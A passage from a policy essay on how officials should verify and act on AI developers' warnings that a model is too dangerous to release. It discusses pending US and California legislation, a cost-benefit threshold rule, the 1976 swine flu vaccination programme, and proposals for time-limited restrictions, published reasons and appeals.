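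The FRONTIER Act would require companies to retain a licensed verifier only if they have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Saxena reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined bill could reach a vote in December. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

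Under the bill, a verifier judges whether a company reduces catastrophic risk enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh the remaining risk. It does not have to say whether the company has overstated the risk. The licence rules also encourage caution. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate protections, unless it had pointed out the problem and the developer ignored its advice. It faces no such penalty for an honest false alarm. A verifier therefore risks little by agreeing with a developer's warning, so officials should give more weight to one that disagrees.

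One clause of the bill does apply to exaggeration. It would require developers to publish a report on each new model when they deploy it, including the results of their risk tests, and would forbid them from knowingly making inaccurate statements in it. The bill counts giving a model to outside organisations to use as deployment, so the clause would probably have covered Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners used to search their own software. But the clause would not cover a model that nobody outside the company had received, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, or statements made in press announcements or private briefings of ministers.

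The bill would also let officials order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings or follow up on a significant change in risk. A company's announcement that its new model was too dangerous to release would surely suggest such a change. But the text before the U.S. House sets no deadline for completing these assessments, so officials might have to respond to the warning before an assessment is finished.

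California's existing law, SB 53, is broader on this point. It forbids developers of advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from those models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban covers exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurances, and it is not limited to formal reports. But a prosecutor would need evidence that the warning was false, which again requires somebody to test the model, and SB 53 does not require an independent test.

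California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. Illinois and New York have similar laws, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). These laws, including Illinois SB 315, aim mainly to catch developers that hide or neglect a danger.

The two bills that Newsom signed on 9 September regulate the checkers. One of them, AB 1405, will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or use staff who were responsible at the client for the same matter within the past 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Registration becomes compulsory in 2029. After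 signing the bills, Newsom told officials to have the registry ready by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary rank of state-approved verifiers. An early version of the bill, which the AI Frontiers essay describes as having failed, would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits. Newsom signed a much weaker version, which makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers don't have to use a verifier, but one that does may pay it at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

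Neither California bill was written with warnings in mind. The audits concern compliance with state law, so an auditor could in principle examine how a developer ensures that its public statements about risk comply with SB 53. But a developer that had exaggerated the risk would have no reason to commission that audit.

The recommendations Newsom's experts made in November would go much further. They would require independent testing during training as well as before release, and let the state revoke verifiers' licences. CalMatters reports that they would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. That protection would help officials check warnings like the anonymous ones from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Compulsory tests would also show what a model can do, whatever its developer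 had said about it.

California's legislature returns on 7 December, but Newsom leaves office in January, and the federal bill could pre-empt the state's plans. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning audits or verification of catastrophic risk. If it passed in that form, California probably could not require developers to accept a state-chosen auditor. Verification would then be compulsory nationwide, but companies would choose their own verifiers.

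The White House accord of 29 September puts even more trust in the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire outside auditors and put a board committee in charge of oversight. President Trump said the companies would "self-police", according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. An auditor of internal controls might check that a company followed its own procedure before issuing a warning, but that would not establish whether the warning was true. The company could also withhold any doubts the auditor raised.

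Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to admit outside evaluators could be more useful for judging danger claims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In November, OpenAI also promised four outside assessors access to its models, code and data. People with that access could tell officials whether a warning matched the company's own results before anyone outside had run any tests.

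The value of both promises depends on terms the companies control. A company that appoints its evaluators, approves what they publish and can ask them to leave has not given up much control over what the public hears about its models. The evaluators would need the right to contradict the company in public, including when they think it has made its model sound more dangerous than it is. Congress could give licensed verifiers the same right by adding a requirement to the FRONTIER Act that they compare what a developer tells the public about a model's dangers with the developer's test results and report any large overstatement or understatement.

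## Deciding before the checks are finished

Even if the law required independent checks, a minister would often have to respond to a warning before the results came in. She could end up acting on a false alarm or ignoring a true warning.

Each mistake harms different people. If she restricts a harmless model, the developer loses sales, its customers lose a product they may depend on, and people who defend computer networks lose a tool for finding flaws. The public may also be slower to believe her next warning. If she ignores a true warning about hacking, the victims could be hospital patients whose operations are cancelled or bank customers who cannot withdraw their money. The developer will complain about a restriction the same day, but the future victims cannot lobby for one because nobody knows yet who they are.

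### A rule for acting on an uncertain claim

An official should take a measure when p × e × L is greater than C. Here p is the probability that the claim is true, e is the share of the harm the measure would prevent, L is the loss if the claim is true and nobody acts, and C is what the measure costs.

Suppose a restriction causes a loss of 1 unit and would prevent half of a 10-unit loss. The official should then impose it if p is above 1 / (0.5 × 10), or 0.2. If she puts p at 0.33, the figure from the earlier example of a developer that profits from warnings, she should impose the restriction, because it prevents an expected loss of 1.65 units and causes a loss of 1.

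Suppose she can order a test that detects 80 per cent of dangerous models and clears 90 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 330 are true and the test confirms 264 of them. It also wrongly confirms 67 of the 670 false ones. A positive result raises p to 264 / 331, or about 0.80. A negative result lowers it to 66 / 669, or about 0.10, which reverses her decision because it is below 0.2.

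A test is worth waiting for only if its result could change the decision. If the possible loss were 100 instead of 10, she should act whenever p was above 0.02, so even a negative result would not stop her. Doctors face a similar choice between treating a patient, testing first and doing nothing. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two probabilities between which testing is useful. In the invented example with a loss of 10, these are about 0.03 and 0.53 if the test itself costs nothing. The restriction would not be justified below 0.03 even after a positive result, and would be justified above 0.53 even after a negative one.

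Waiting is also risky, because the harm may begin before the result arrives. Suppose the test takes a tenth of the time the restriction would last, and both the harm and the cost are spread evenly over the restriction period. The table shows the expected benefit of each option minus its cost.

| Course of action | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Restrict the model and never test it | 0.65 |
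| Wait for the test and restrict only if it is positive | 0.89 |
| Restrict at once and lift the restriction if the test is negative | 0.96 |

The official's best choice is to impose the restriction at once and still run the test, but only if she can easily undo the restriction. If imposing it would do lasting damage greater than about a tenth of its full harm, even if she later lifted it, she should wait for the test.

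People who agree on the evidence may still disagree about the size of the loss. If a colleague thinks the loss would be 5, the threshold rises to 0.4 and he should oppose a restriction that she supports. An official who imagines a worldwide collapse of computer networks can justify almost any measure to prevent it, even if she thinks it very unlikely. She should count only the harm that this model would add before other developers' models could cause the same harm.

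Officials also tend to forget e, the share of the harm that a suspension would prevent. If rival models with the same ability stay on sale, suspending one model might prevent only a tenth of the harm. The threshold in the example then rises to 1, so the suspension is not worth its cost even if the developer is certain to be right.

### The swine flu decision of 1976

The US government faced a similar decision in February 1976, when a flu virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic spread from person to person among army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey, infecting more than 200. Vaccine makers had just finished the year's production and were about to slaughter the roosters that fertilised the eggs used to make vaccine. Losing the roosters would have delayed any new vaccine by months. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population.

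The 1976 swine flu programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. In December officials stopped the vaccinations because recipients seemed to be developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, more often than expected. David Sencer, who had led the Center for Disease Control, lost his job soon after the programme ended. He and Millar still defended the decision to vaccinate in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), arguing that when people might die, doing too much is a smaller mistake than doing too little.

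Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg studied the episode for the US health department. In a chapter called *Reflections*, they criticised Sencer for combining two decisions, whether to make the vaccine and whether to inject people with it. Only the first had a deadline, because of the roosters. The government could have produced the vaccine at once and started mass vaccination only after an agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a certain size.

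Sencer and Millar replied that the virus might have spread faster than anyone could organise vaccinations. Some state officials who had doubted the programme told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried it out within two months of a new outbreak. If so, waiting for a trigger would have kept much of the protection and avoided most of the harm. But those officials made their estimate after they knew the outcome.

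Neustadt and Fineberg also report one scientist's explanation of the advisers' reasoning. He considered four outcomes, with or without a pandemic and with or without a vaccination programme, and thought health would suffer avoidable harm only in a pandemic without a programme. This reasoning sets C at zero, so the programme is justified at any probability of a pandemic above zero. Setting C at zero was a mistake because the programme could itself harm people, as the cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome show.

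A government facing a danger claim can also make its decisions separately. On the first day, it can ask for access to the model and draft a restriction, but issue the restriction only if testers reproduce a named attack that the best public model cannot carry out. The developer, the testers and the public would then know in advance what would lead the government to issue it.

### Four measures, from cheapest to most drastic

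The more a measure costs, and the harder it is to reverse, the more evidence officials should require.

| Measure | Cost if the claim proves false | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Tell defenders to patch and prepare | Small, because the work also stops ordinary attacks | The claim itself |
| Request access to the model | Some staff time for the developer and the testers | A specific claim of serious harm |
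| Restrict who may use the model | Excluded defenders and customers lose a tool | An independent test that includes a comparison model |
| Suspend the model | Everyone loses it, and some customers will not return | The same, plus evidence that safeguards fail and that attackers could not simply switch to another model |

Officials can tell organisations to patch their software at once, because this is good advice even if p is zero. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave such advice in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*. It blamed the coming wave of patches on "technical debt", the backlog of problems that builds up when companies put short-term gains ahead of resilient products. AI makes these problems quicker to exploit, but they existed before Mythos.

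The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gave similar advice on 22 June. They told organisations to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, install patches faster, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse their response to a break-in, according to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*. This work takes time, and a rushed patch can break a system, so officials should still say which systems to deal with first.

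Officials also need little evidence to request access to the model. A developer that has publicly warned that its model could cause serious harm can hardly claim the government has no reason to examine it. If the developer refuses, that helps officials judge how far to trust the warning.

A government should have an independent test showing that a model can do what the developer says, and that models already on sale cannot, before it restricts who can use the model. It should also have some reason to think the people it excludes are more dangerous than the people it admits. In April, the White House objected to wider access for Mythos. That objection would have been easier to judge if officials had published evidence on either point.

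Suspension needs the strongest evidence because lifting it does not undo all the damage. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that the June suspension had made customers realise it might be unwise to rely on American models for anything essential. More American businesses were also talking about models they could download and run themselves. The most capable of these were Chinese, and users can remove their safeguards. The suspension may have pushed some customers towards models that are harder to control.

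If an attack is already under way, an official may have to suspend a model before anyone has tested it. The suspension should then last days instead of weeks, and lapse unless a test supports it.

A government can also justify acting on less evidence when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because it can end a one-month delay at any time but can never reverse publication. The delay may therefore be justified even if p is fairly low. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* proposes giving regulators legal power to pause a release when a model's abilities cross a predefined threshold. As an example, it cites California's SB 53, which refers to 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A predefined threshold could prevent arguments about what counts as serious harm, but officials would still have to estimate how likely the harm was.

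European law offers another test of whether a measure is reasonable. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) calls for precautionary measures to be proportionate, non-discriminatory, transparent and coherent. The official summary, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, adds that officials should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of doing nothing, and treat similar cases alike. The June order would have been hard to reconcile with that last requirement, because it covered Anthropic's models but not OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5.

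According to EUR-Lex, the authorities may also require a producer, case by case, to prove that its product is not dangerous. This is a reasonable requirement for a developer that has said its model is too dangerous to release and later wants to sell it. The developer has already said that the model is dangerous without safeguards, so it should have to show that the safeguards work.

### Expiry dates, published reasons and appeals

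A restriction imposed before the checks are finished should end on a fixed date unless officials renew it. The World Health Organization's temporary recommendations, for example, expire after three months unless renewed, according to ASIL's *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)*. The organisation's rules set no time limit for its longer-term "standing" recommendations, but its director-general gave those on COVID-19 and mpox end dates.

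Three months is probably too long for an AI model. AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview within a week of the announcement, and a rival model matched those results within weeks. A 30-day restriction would give testers time to work and require officials to review it before the comparison models were out of date. Under EU food law, officials must review a provisional measure within a reasonable period that depends on the risk and on the information needed to resolve the uncertainty, according to a court judgment published by BAILII, a legal database.

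In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy proposed a maximum length for the US review of AI models. After that, the developer would be free to release the model unless the government named a legal power to restrict it for longer and gave its reasons. She pointed to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI limited to selected partners in late June at the government's request. Nobody had defined when the review began, what would justify extending it or what would happen when it ended. The government approved a wider release by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

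A developer could abuse automatic release by sending testers the wrong version of a model and waiting for time to run out. The clock should therefore start only when testers have everything they need, and pause if the developer delays them. An understaffed agency could also miss the deadline, allowing a dangerous model to be released. But a government can hire more testers, and a deadline gives it more reason to do so than an open-ended restriction would.

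Officials should publish their reasons even when they have to keep some evidence secret. De Mooy notes that the US government has long published the thresholds that make encryption or computing hardware subject to export controls, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She would let officials withhold technical findings about an AI model, but not the fact that a review took place, how long it lasted or how it ended. Without such rules, companies cannot tell what officials want. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process that summer an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

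Developers also need a quick way to appeal to someone other than the official who made the decision. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that the president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. But it wants Congress to make that power subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override, partly because a president could use it against companies he disliked.

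Courts have already ruled on other US actions against Anthropic. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that one court permanently blocked a designation on constitutional and procedural grounds, while an appeals court upheld another. But the June order lasted only 18 days, and an ordinary lawsuit could easily take longer. A useful appeal would need a judge or tribunal able to read classified evidence and rule within about a week.

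### How to word an unverified warning

An official warning should tell readers who made the claim, what anyone else has checked, what they should do, and when to expect more information. For example:

> Company A says its new model can break into widely used business software. No government has tested the model. We have asked for access and will report what we find by 30 May. Whatever the tests show, install outstanding security updates this week and check that you can restore your systems from backups.

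If officials have secret test results, they should say so, even if they cannot publish them. Readers can then tell whether the government has its own evidence or is repeating the developer's claim. Sencer and Millar quote a government pandemic plan's advice to officials that "making clear what is not known is as important as stating what is known".

A warning is harder to misreport if it names an event and a date. One sentence in the Five Eyes warning in June was imprecise, and news reports exaggerated it. The agencies wrote that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". They also wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months", without making clear what would happen in that time. The CBS News headline *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* turned this into a prediction that AI would defeat security systems. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered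 cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* said that such attacks might be months away, although it also quoted the agencies saying that adversaries were already using AI.

It also matters who delivers the warning. Sencer and Millar came to think that Ford's press conference and the pictures of his own vaccination had been mistakes, because they made a public health programme look political. They also thought a programme is harder to change or stop once it is identified with the president. A minister can avoid some of these problems by letting the testing institute explain the evidence and speaking only about what the government will do.

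### Who gets restricted access

A government that supports restricted release also helps choose who can defend themselves with the model. De Mooy wrote in August that about 100 organisations had access to restricted American models, but that nobody had published the criteria for choosing those organisations. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) says that the criteria were still secret in October and that it was unclear whether developers could share models with foreign governments.

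Even a government agency can lose access to a model. BetaKit's *Five Eyes alliance warns of potential AI-powered cyber threat “crises”* reports that Canada's cybersecurity centre got access to Mythos in June and that the US order cut it off the same month. When Canada co-signed a warning about advanced AI, it had no access to one of the models that had prompted the warning.

Maintainers of widely used software should get access to the model first, because when they fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. A bank that scans only its own systems mainly protects itself. Operators of hospitals, power grids and payment systems should come next, if they have staff who can act on what the model finds. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, found in September that AI was revealing flaws faster than many firms could respond. The law firm TLT (2026) reports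 that the regulator thought a firm's controls and human oversight mattered more than which model it used.

Small hospitals, local councils and firms with old equipment may never get access to the model, and restricted release can leave them worse off for a time. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI helps them exploit it sooner, so organisations that are slow to install it are in more danger than before. A government that backs restricted release should therefore pay for help with patching as well as choosing who gets the model.

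### Signs of relying too much on the developer

The clearest sign that officials are relying too much on the developer is that they cite no other source. When several agencies issue warnings, as they did in April, anyone judging the response should trace each warning back to whoever ran the model.

A second source can be hard to find. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that private companies own nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go into the private sector. An official who asks for the best-informed expert will often get one who works for a developer. Neustadt and Fineberg found a similar problem among flu specialists, who knew one another well and tended to oversell their shared conclusions. Neustadt and Fineberg recommended that competent scientists from outside the group check the reasoning.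 For a warning about hacking, the outsiders could be engineers who run large networks and have no stake in an AI company.

Officials also make a mistake if they call a model uniquely dangerous but cannot name the model they compared it with. Without a comparison, they have no basis for estimating how much harm a restriction would prevent, and they may restrict one product while attackers use another.

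A missing review date suggests that nobody has decided what evidence would change the policy. Neustadt and Fineberg thought Ford's advisers should have specified at the start which findings would make them change course, when they expected those findings, and what they would do instead. By July 1976 there had been no further outbreak, but Ford's health officials still told him that a pandemic was possible and its probability "unknown". They could have repeated that advice for years without giving him a reason to stop.
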